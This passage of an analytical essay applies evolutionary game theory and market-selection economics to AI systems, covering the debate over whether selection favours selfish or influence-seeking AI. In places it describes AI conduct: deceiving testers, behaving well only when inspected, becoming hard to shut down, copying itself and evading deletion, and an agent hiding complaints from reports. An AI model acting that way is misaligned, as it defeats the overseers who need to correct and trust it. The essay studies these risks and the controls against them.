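So far, the self-promoting variant's advantage has not depended on how common it is. Aggression is different because it works against opponents who give way but backfires against those who fight. In 1973 Price and the biologist John Maynard Smith analysed this with the hawk–dove game.

Suppose two systems want the same block of compute, which is worth V to whichever gets it. A hawk presses its claim until it wins or suffers damage, perhaps by flooding the scheduler with requests or refusing to release chips. A dove backs off as soon as its opponent fights, and shares the block with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or paying C, the cost of conflict, which might be a crashed job or a suspended account. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are:

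| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C) ÷ 2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | V ÷ 2 = 2 |

In a population of doves, every system earns 2. A lone hawk among them earns 4, so aggression spreads. As it spreads, hawks meet one another more often and their advantage shrinks. If h is the share of plays that are aggressive, a hawk earns −3h + 4(1 − h) on average and a dove earns 2(1 − h). These are equal when h is 0.4, which is V ÷ C. The average payoff has then fallen from 2 to 1.2. The entire loss comes from fights, which break out in 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4).

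This mixture is evolutionarily stable, which means that no rare alternative can spread when nearly everyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a strategy as stable if it earns more against itself than any alternative earns against it. If the two tie, the strategy must earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Fighting 40% of the time meets this second condition. A pure hawk earns 1.2 against the mixed strategy, the same as the mixed strategy earns against itself. But the mixed strategy loses only 1.2 against a hawk, while a hawk loses 3 against another hawk.

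A stable population is not necessarily good for its members. The population of doves earned more, but a single hawk was enough to disrupt it. Stability also means that the effects of a one-off intervention can start to reverse. Suppose that four in ten systems always fight, and a regulator forces half of them to become doves. With hawks at 20%, a hawk earns 2.6 and a dove 1.6, so aggression starts to spread again.

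If V exceeds C, a hawk earns more than a dove against either kind of opponent, and aggression takes over completely:

| Value of the block (V) | Cost of conflict (C) | Aggressive plays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 40 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 0.8 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 makes every system worse off because it deters none of them from fighting. A penalty reduces fighting only if it is larger than the prize. The last row roughly represents a plateau that begins with a chip shortage. The block is worth twice as much, but the average system gains less (0.8 instead of 1.2) because many more systems fight.

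### Who sets the cost of conflict?

C is an injury among animals, but people would set most of it for AI systems, at least while they control the hardware and the contracts. A cloud company can close the account of a system that hoards chips. Customers can drop a vendor whose agent starts fights with other software, and courts and regulators can impose fines. A company that owns both systems in a fight would bear all the losses, so it has a good reason to forbid fighting. Cowen's post makes the related point that people can use contracts to reward AI systems for good work, and can stop investing in systems that shirk.

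Not all of these people would want a high C. For example, a cloud company might profit when rivals bid against each other for scarce chips, and so be slow to punish the more aggressive ones.

The penalty also has to reduce copying of the variant that incurred it. If Alder pays a fine but its engineers never trace the fine to the prompt responsible, they will keep copying that prompt. For selection, C is then zero, however large the fine.

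People can sometimes prevent fights without a bigger penalty. Suppose each system follows the rule of fighting for the block if it reserved it first and backing off otherwise. Two such systems never fight each other, and if each is equally likely to hold the reservation, they earn 2 on average, as much as two doves do. Against them a pure hawk earns 0.5 and a pure dove earns 1, so the rule is evolutionarily stable. A cloud company could implement it with an ordinary booking system. The rule stops being stable if V rises above C, because a system then does better by fighting for the block regardless of who reserved it.

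### What the models leave out

All of these models simplify, and the simplifications don't all push in the same direction.

In these models, an agent's traits stay fixed, so an agent that promotes itself this week will still do so next week. In practice, the supplier of the underlying model might update it overnight and change the behaviour of every agent built on it. The models also use very large populations. In a small population, chance can easily eliminate a variant before its advantage shows. If the number of copies that a deployment leaves each week varies randomly around an average of 1.05 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for random counts), a single new deployment has only about a 9% chance of founding a lasting lineage.

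The hawk–dove game assumes that opponents meet at random. Copies of one system might meet each other more often than that, for instance because one company runs most of the agents in a data centre. Suppose that in 20% of meetings a system is certain to face its own type, and the rest are random. With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable share of aggression drops from 40% to 15%, because hawks run into other hawks more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar effect in a game about dividing a cake. With random pairing, an equal split evolves about 62% of the time. With the same 20% tendency to meet one's own kind, it becomes almost certain. (Repeated meetings between the same systems, which these models also leave out, can change the outcome as well.)

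Foresight is probably the most important thing the replicator equation leaves out. In the equation, buyers keep whatever worked last week, and nobody steps in. Suppose instead that regulators notice the self-promoting variant when it reaches 10%, after about 49 weeks, and from then on require owners to catch 10% of its deployments each week. The variant falls back to 1% about 42 weeks later. Imitation also can't produce a strategy that nobody is using yet, but an engineer can invent one, such as a better way to detect self-promotion or a subtler way to do it.

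AI systems might also anticipate selection and adapt to it on purpose, which Lo and Zhao acknowledge their model does not include. Such a system could behave well whenever it expected an inspection and otherwise behave as before, which would make it less likely to be caught.

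## Does selection favour systems that seek power?

Selection favours power-seeking systems only if seeking power leads to more copies of them. Hendrycks started a dispute in 2023 about whether it would, and philosophers and evolutionary biologists have since joined. Nearly everyone involved agrees that AI systems copying themselves beyond human control would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close that danger is and whether companies and customers already control selection by choosing which systems to keep.

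### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with a story about delegation. Companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper than people, and at first they check the results carefully. After months without a mistake, they check less. They give the agents vaguer instructions, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses to do this loses to its rivals. By then, the designers' intentions matter less than which agents happen to do well and spread. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent this, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

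He also sees this process in the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models pick up abilities that their makers neither planned nor predicted. Performance rose at each step while people understood less of what the systems were doing. This history shows developers giving up transparency for better performance, but a case of an unsafe product beating a safer one of equal ability would better support the argument.

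Nature offers plenty of support for the second premise. Male lions often kill other males' cubs because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. Hendrycks thinks selection will likewise favour AI systems with looser rules of conduct. If Alder forbids its airline agent to break the law and Birch only forbids its agent to get caught, Birch's agent has more options and should usually do better. But extra options help only an agent that uses them well. If each violation earns Birch $1,000 but the 2% that are discovered cost it $100,000 each, Birch loses an average of $1,000 per violation and would do better with Alder's rule.

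His example of self-preservation is more convincing. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance, owners will tend to keep the entangled one. Even if Birch's agent wanted nothing, an airline might keep it for years because it has the only full record of the airline's refund rules.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour power-seeking agents for two reasons. An agent with more money and influence can do more of what its owner wants, and it can also press its users to keep using it. Pressing users is power-seeking if the owner objects, but Alder would be delighted with an agent that sought influence by winning it more passengers. Companies choosing agents are therefore likely to favour influence-seeking that serves the company long before they favour any that works against it.

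Much also depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. *AI and Evolution*, his summary of the paper, compares this to people's effect on gorillas, which are at risk because their needs conflict with human goals. He also often counts it as selfish when an AI system automates a job and leaves someone unemployed. Selection plausibly favours selfishness in this sense, which would include a ticket machine that replaces a clerk. But Hendrycks also concludes that selfish agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", a much stronger claim that doesn't follow.

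### Kinship and reciprocity

Animals do help one another, and biologists have two standard explanations. Kinship is the simpler. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, a tendency to help relatives can spread if

r × B > C

where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the benefit to the one that receives help, and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. For full siblings r is 0.5, so giving up one offspring pays if the sibling gains more than two. Two copies of the same AI agent have an r of about 1, so a habit of giving up one deployment could spread if another copy gained more than one. Between an agent and an airline passenger r is zero, and no benefit to the passenger is large enough.

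Reciprocity can work even between non-relatives, as long as the helper is likely to get something back, either from the one it helped or through a good reputation. According to Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Hendrycks thinks neither mechanism is likely to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking. Presumably people would then have little to offer in return.

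The argument that AI systems would gain little from cooperating with people is weaker if progress levels off before AI can do everything better than people. People would still have skills worth trading for, and they would own the chips, the bank accounts and the contracts. An agent that treats passengers well, for example, can get its contract renewed. That is the kind of return reciprocity requires, and it would be available as long as people decided on renewals and could tell good treatment from bad.

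An agent's success can also depend on people's success even if they aren't related. Mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only along with their hosts. Biologists call the appearance of a new, larger unit of selection like this a transition in individuality. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* asks whether people are already undergoing another such transition or are about to. An agent that only Alder can copy has a little of this dependence, because it disappears if Alder goes bankrupt. But it depends on Alder rather than on passengers, so it could still do well by overcharging them.

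### Influence-seekers that do their jobs well

Hendrycks's argument requires selfish systems to do better than others, while the argument in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) requires them only to do as well. In the second part of that essay, Christiano points out that training tries out huge numbers of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. If some of these combine a good understanding of the world with a wish for influence, they will score well too, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. An airline agent with that motive would rebook passengers as promptly and politely as an agent without it.

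Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano built a formal model, and Cowen complained about this in Hendrycks's case. A model would have made the difference between their arguments clear. In the Price equation, Hendrycks's argument requires a positive covariance between how selfish a system is and how much it is copied. Christiano's influence-seekers survive even if that covariance is zero, because selection then neither spreads nor removes them. How common they are would depend on how often training produces them.

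Christiano says he doesn't know how often that is. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few would match what its makers intended, so influence-seeking could be common. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to help its score. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to avoid it.

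Selecting for good behaviour can increase the share of AI systems that seek influence. Suppose that 10% of candidate agents are influence-seekers. They pass every test because they aim to meet whatever standard the testers use, while 20% of the straightforward agents fail each round for being too blunt. Influence-seekers then make up 12% of the agents that remain after one round and 25% after five. If 30% of the influence-seekers also failed each round, their share would drop to about 5% after five rounds. A test therefore helps only if influence-seekers fail it more often than other agents do.

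Christiano therefore thinks that suppressing influence-seekers depends on understanding more than they do. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the suppression has to be automated, and the systems doing it are subject to the same pressures. A plateau would help because testers could keep learning while the systems they test stopped getting smarter.

A plateau in AI progress would not remove the worry that selection favours systems that seek influence. Christiano extends this worry beyond training to any economy where engineers use trial and error to build better automated companies. In his account, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless for as long as misbehaviour would lose them influence. They start misbehaving when so much depends on automation that people could no longer recover from many systems failing together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.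 If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would have warned them. Dependence on automation could grow to that level during a long plateau, without any advance in AI capability.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI products can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this reveals little about which traits will spread. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the textbook case in one respect and far from it in another. For AI products, the comparison looks roughly like this:

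| | Typical wild population | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of genes | Mostly changes that engineers make on purpose |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals and older products |
| Who selects | Nobody | Companies, customers and regulators |

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" when companies copy one another's ideas, particularly from published models, because copying mixes their systems' lines of descent. This is right about whole lineages. If Birch copies everything that makes Alder's agent successful, Alder's lineage gains no lasting lead. But a trait that can move between lineages may spread faster than one that can't. Antibiotic resistance, for example, often spreads when bacteria pass genes to unrelated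 bacteria. Similarly, if a prompt makes Alder's airline agent hard to replace, Birch could copy it in an afternoon.

Complete redesigns are a better reason to doubt the Darwinian picture, because they can erase the traits that selection has built up. However, redesigns would be rarer if AI progress levelled off.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is foresight. Engineers partly understand what they build and can predict some of the effects of a change. They use this knowledge to decide which variants to make and which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the decision about what to keep has more effect. For example, a breeder who selects for tameness can produce tame animals even if the variation is random.

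### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and have killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. This breeding met Lewontin's conditions, but it produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. They say he uses a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI, and then a narrow sense, in which nobody is choosing, to predict what selection will produce.

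In biology, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, exists because its developer chose to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, which would put such systems at a disadvantage.

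Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and it limits how reassuring their argument can be. A company that wants an agent to lock in customers and crush rivals will be able to get one through domestication.

A clever system might also notice which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretence can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, who argues that selection produces the selfishness, but it doesn't answer Christiano, whose influence-seekers get their motives in training and only have to survive selection.

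Boudry and Friederich think that competition can make a technology safer when buyers, regulators and courts all demand it. Airlines, for example, compete partly on safety, and those that neglect it may not survive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower its safety standards.

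Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from both reactors and aeroplanes. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators can't concentrate on a few known kinds of failure, and engineers don't understand its inner workings as they do an aeroplane's. They reply that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity. But they concede a good deal by adding that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous after a dormant gene became active again.

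Aviation also has an advantage that they don't discuss, which is that crashes are public and investigators can usually find the cause. If an airline's AI agent slowly makes itself harder to replace, there is no visible failure to investigate, and the airline renews the contract because the cost per call is low.

Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's idea of "unconscious selection" but make little use of it. Owners keep their favourite animals with no thought of changing the breed, and the breed changes anyway. Most buying probably works the same way. Customers can breed a trait out of AI products if they notice it and dislike it enough to pay for an alternative. They can't do this with traits they can't see, though their choices still affect how far those traits spread.

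### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. Its abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints, describes AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These match what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral, respectively.

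The three scientists think the ability to evolve is a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes their focus on evolution and agrees that the debate dwells too much on superintelligence. But he rejects most of the scientists' objections to the comparison with domestic animals.

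One objection is that nobody controls what AI systems are selected for. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify an open model, and each of them selects for something different. A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for holding users' attention and a criminal for getting past filters. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the three scientists' view that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", and replies that husbandry was always like this. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made separate choices, many of them without thinking about it, and produced very different breeds. He thinks that having many selectors with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on selfishness.

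His reply works as long as the tastes differ. An airline, a hospital and a tax office want different things from their agents, but all would rather not pay staff to check the work. If every buyer rewards agents that need less checking, agents in every market will drift towards needing less of it, however varied they are otherwise. The buyers may not intend this, and thousands of them are harder to correct than one.

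Boudry also says that someone who selects an AI system for addictiveness is still a breeder, much like a tobacco company designing a cigarette, and that the harm comes from human intentions. That description seems right, but it matters less for predicting what AI systems will be like, since the addictive ones spread either way. It does affect the remedy, because fines and lawsuits can target a company but not an ecosystem.

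### Does selecting for ability weaken control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a stronger objection about what people select for. Farmers choose animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which don't affect whether the animals can escape human control. AI buyers choose systems for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be better at deceiving people and avoiding restrictions. Difficulty of control would then be a correlated trait, meaning that it changes when people select for a trait linked to it.

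A small extension of the Price equation shows how much improvement in ability buyers would give up to stop AI agents becoming harder to control. Suppose that ability and difficulty of control have a correlation of 0.3 across agents, that copies inherit both perfectly, and that buyers reward only ability. By the time selection has raised average ability by one standard deviation (a standard measure of how much the agents vary), difficulty of control has risen by 0.3 standard deviations, although nobody chose it. Buyers can cancel that rise by penalising difficulty of control 0.3 times as strongly as they reward ability, but ability then improves about 9% less. With a correlation of 0.8, cancelling the rise reduces the improvement by 64%, and few companies would give up so much voluntarily.

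Boudry in effect puts the correlation near zero. He points out that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program contains information only about chess, and Boudry and Friederich themselves describe such a program as having no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. An airline agent that runs on a general language model was trained on text about audits, contracts and office politics, so chess programs are weak evidence about it. A small system trained only to read X-rays is much more like the chess program.

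A plateau would weaken this objection but not remove it. If the best systems stopped improving, buyers at the top of the market could no longer select for greater ability. They could still choose agents with more tools, wider permissions and less supervision. Each of these makes an agent more useful and harder to control, even if it is no cleverer.

The *PNAS* paper argues that AI models already deceive people in ways that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is too early to call this deception, because models trained on human writing will continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories usually go. He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave badly, so selection seems to work against deception. But that can only be true of deception that companies detect, and the record of corrections can't show how much goes undetected.

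### How near is uncontrolled copying?

In a letter published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry said the paper overstates how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and have broken into other computers to do it. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities would allow a change from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario.

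In his essay, Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he notes that human hunters drove several large animals to extinction.

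One of his readers added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Feral AI systems would likewise start out with the habits of domesticated ones. How long they kept each habit would depend on whether it helped them survive. Refusing to use someone else's computer without permission would probably be one of the first habits they lost.

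Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong, because people can test complex AI systems only by watching how they behave, and such tests can miss rare disasters. If an agent passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles a million calls a day would fail about 300 times a day.

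The reply's appeal to precaution is less convincing. It cites the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and concludes that people should deal with the risk according to the worst outcome experts consider possible. But the declaration refers to cost-effective measures, so somebody still has to compare each measure's cost with its benefit. The reply also counts several experts' shared "intuition" as evidence, although its title calls the threat too grave to leave to intuition.

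### Keeping copying under human control

Above all, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". They argue that imperfect control of evolving AI would favour systems that evade it, just as an antibiotic that kills most bacteria leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

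Suppose, for example, that 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system are at large, and that their number would grow by 50% a week if nobody intervened. Defenders find and delete half of them every week. One copy has a change that makes it harder to spot, so defenders have only a 20% chance each week of finding it, and the same chance of finding each of its descendants.

| | Copies at start | Share deleted each week | Weekly growth | Expected copies after 24 weeks |
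|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copies | 999 | 50% | × 0.75 | about 1 |
| Evasive copies | 1 | 20% | × 1.2 | about 80 |

The defenders would see their numbers improve for months while the evasive copies took over.

However, imperfect control can still work. If the defenders could delete 40% of the evasive copies each week, their number would fall by a tenth a week and they would eventually disappear as well. In this example, deleting any share above one third is enough, provided that defenders can do so for every variant, including later ones. Similarly, people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everybody. The required share rises with the speed of copying. If each copy could turn into four a week, perhaps because computing had become cheap during a long plateau, defenders would have to delete more than three quarters of them each week.

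Absolute control over AI systems is already impossible, because people have downloaded open-weight models billions of times and no authority can recall those files. An authority could still restrict the large amounts of computing that many copies need to run, which would slow their growth even if it never found them all.

Central control also has dangers. An authority that decides which AI systems may multiply would hold enormous influence, and companies would have strong reasons to try to capture it. Its mistakes would affect every system at once, whereas separate breeders at least make different mistakes. Much copying is also too routine for a person to review case by case. When a storm cancels hundreds of flights, Alder may need 5,000 extra copies of its agent within minutes. A person could set a limit in advance but could hardly approve each copy.

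Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest something more practical. Regulators can't act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, they argue, until they can measure where a system falls. They would have assessors look for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
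- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or the system rewriting its own instructions.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- The system can act on the outside world, for instance through a web browser or a cloud account.

Alder's agent might well have the last four properties. It lacks the first if only Alder's engineers can start new copies, and that would be the most important one to keep it from gaining.

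Rana and Singh would also make release depend on certain conditions. A system could not buy its own cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to pass shutdown tests, and its developer would have to be able to revoke every variant. Most of these are yes-or-no rules, although they ask for measurable thresholds. One possible measure is the average number of further copies an unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If that number is below one, an outbreak dies out. Security teams could estimate it by releasing harmless test copies inside a closed network, though a real attacker's copies might spread more effectively.

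Developers would also have to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, fine-tuned parts and merged models went into each version. These records would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped, because Alder's engineers could use them to trace a fine to the prompt that caused it and see which other products had inherited that prompt. This modest measure fits the Rio Declaration's standard better than absolute control does.

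None of these controls would stop people from choosing to copy a system that seeks power. If Alder's agent hides complaints from its weekly reports and airlines respond by ordering more copies, the trait spreads even though a person has authorised and signed for every copy.

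## What does competition for customers reward?

During a plateau, customers' decisions to buy, renew or cancel would do much to determine which AI products survive. Economic research suggests that this process favours firms that make money and keep some of it. Whether those firms also treat customers well depends largely on what customers can check.

### Success without anyone aiming at it

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that firms survive if they make a profit, whether through skill, imitation or luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might think they had planned well. If someone moves the petrol to another road, different travellers keep going, although nobody has changed course.

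Firms also only need to be better than their actual rivals. If every airline agent on the market misstates the refund rules in 3% of calls, none of them loses customers because of it.

Lasting success is weak evidence of skill. In an example Alchian borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each the same player would have been ahead the whole time. Luck may also explain much of an AI product's three-year lead in its market, and engineers who copy the product may copy traits that did not contribute to its success.

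Alchian compared imitation to heredity, since firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. But he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best strategy, because conditions change too much for the firm to compare one attempt with the next. A plateau in AI progress would keep one important condition steady, so companies could learn more reliably what sells, whether it is an improvement or a trick.

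### Holding on to resources

Milton Friedman, another economist, used a similar argument to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits: those that didn't would go out of business. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, its owners decide how much to withdraw, and it fails if its capital runs out. "Profit" means the expected value of all payments to investors, with later payments counting for less. Extra capital brings diminishing returns, so a profit-maximising firm lets its capital grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because its reserve never grows beyond that level, a run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

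Suppose Alder has a $5 million reserve. Each quarter it has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. If it pays its owners everything above $5 million, it is certain to fail eventually, after about 18 years on average, and has a 19% chance of failing within five years. If it keeps everything, its chance of ever failing falls to 13%, and its chance of failing within five years falls to 8%. Dutta and Radner show that a firm can also pay its owners steadily, at a rate below its average earnings, and still have some chance of lasting forever.

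Such firms can find investors as long as they could pay more than the going rate of return. They offer investors the going rate and keep some of the difference. If new firms are varied enough, then after a long time practically all the survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits.

Selection among AI products can therefore favour holding on to money or compute, even if no system wants either. A product with a reserve survives a bad year that ends an equally good rival without one. However, the reserve usually belongs to the company, so it protects all of Alder's variants and doesn't help one spread at another's expense. That would change if individual agents kept their own earnings. Takeovers could also matter, because a cash-rich firm is an attractive target. Dutta and Radner leave open whether takeovers would change their result.

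A firm can also survive by weakening its rivals. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power may outlast profit-maximisers if giving up some of its own profit reduces theirs by more. The owner of a general model could do this by selling its own airline agent at a loss until Alder and Birch closed.

### Do accurate systems win?

Some AI systems, such as trading agents, earn money directly from their predictions. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews research showing that markets favour investors with accurate beliefs if investors are equally patient and markets are "complete", meaning that people can trade on every possible outcome. Investors with wrong beliefs bet too much on things that don't happen, so the wealth eventually goes to those with accurate beliefs.

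Patience can matter more than accuracy, though. For example, two trading agents might repeatedly bet against each other on an event with a true probability of 60%. One knows this and the other thinks it is 50%, and each splits its money across the two outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. The accurate agent's wealth then grows about 2% per round faster. But if its owner withdraws 3% each round and the other owner withdraws nothing, the less accurate agent eventually holds nearly all the wealth.

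Markets can also favour wrong beliefs when they are incomplete, meaning that some kinds of trade are impossible. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that such markets do not reliably select for accuracy. For example, over-optimistic investors may push the price of an asset so high that investors with accurate beliefs sensibly save less and spend more now. The accurate investors' share of the wealth then shrinks, even though they have made no mistake.

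Markets for AI products are far from complete. An airline that thinks Birch exaggerates its agent's abilities can refuse to buy the agent, but usually has no way to bet against Birch, so more trusting airlines can keep Birch in business for years.

### What buyers can check

Economists distinguish between qualities that buyers can check before they buy, those they learn from use, and those they may never find out. Competition should affect them differently:

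| When an airline can check | Examples for an airline agent | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Price, speed, languages, scores on published tests | Improves them |
| After using it | Mistakes in rebooking, breakdowns, how pleasant it is to work with | Improves them if airlines can leave |
| Rarely or never | Complaints missing from reports, advice that quietly serves the seller | Erodes them if honesty costs money |

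OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model can score well on tests and still disappoint users. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Ten days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative, largely because the model often misjudged what people wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that making models nicer to work with would be a priority for coming releases. Learning from use should work this way, provided that users notice the fault.

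Guessing is harder to notice because a confident wrong answer looks much like a right one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model that fails to give a right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If two models with these rates each answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, one would give about 1 wrong answer and the other about 15. A buyer who compared only the number of right answers would see no difference.

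Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall result, with 79% right and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. So competition hasn't pushed leading models towards the same level of caution. Perhaps buyers care more about knowledge, or many of them never see these figures.

Publishing the figures lets buyers check how often a model guesses before they buy it, which should encourage developers to reduce guessing. OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The test may have contributed to that, but comparing two models isn't enough to prove it.

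### Training AI to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train AI to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winners. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

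They tested the trained models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback, with wins measured against the same model before training:

| Task and problem measured | Model | Wins after training | Texts with the problem before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
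| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Problems increased in most cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model described a watch case as made of soft silicone, which was not in the product description. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements.

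El and Zou's sales result is weaker than their abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, so deception may have been a by-product of the training rather than the reason for success. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The clearest warning comes from Qwen on social media, where false posts nearly tripled.

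The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and location. The models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). However, they only said which description made them more likely to buy. They never received the products, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or leave an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims.

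### Flattery

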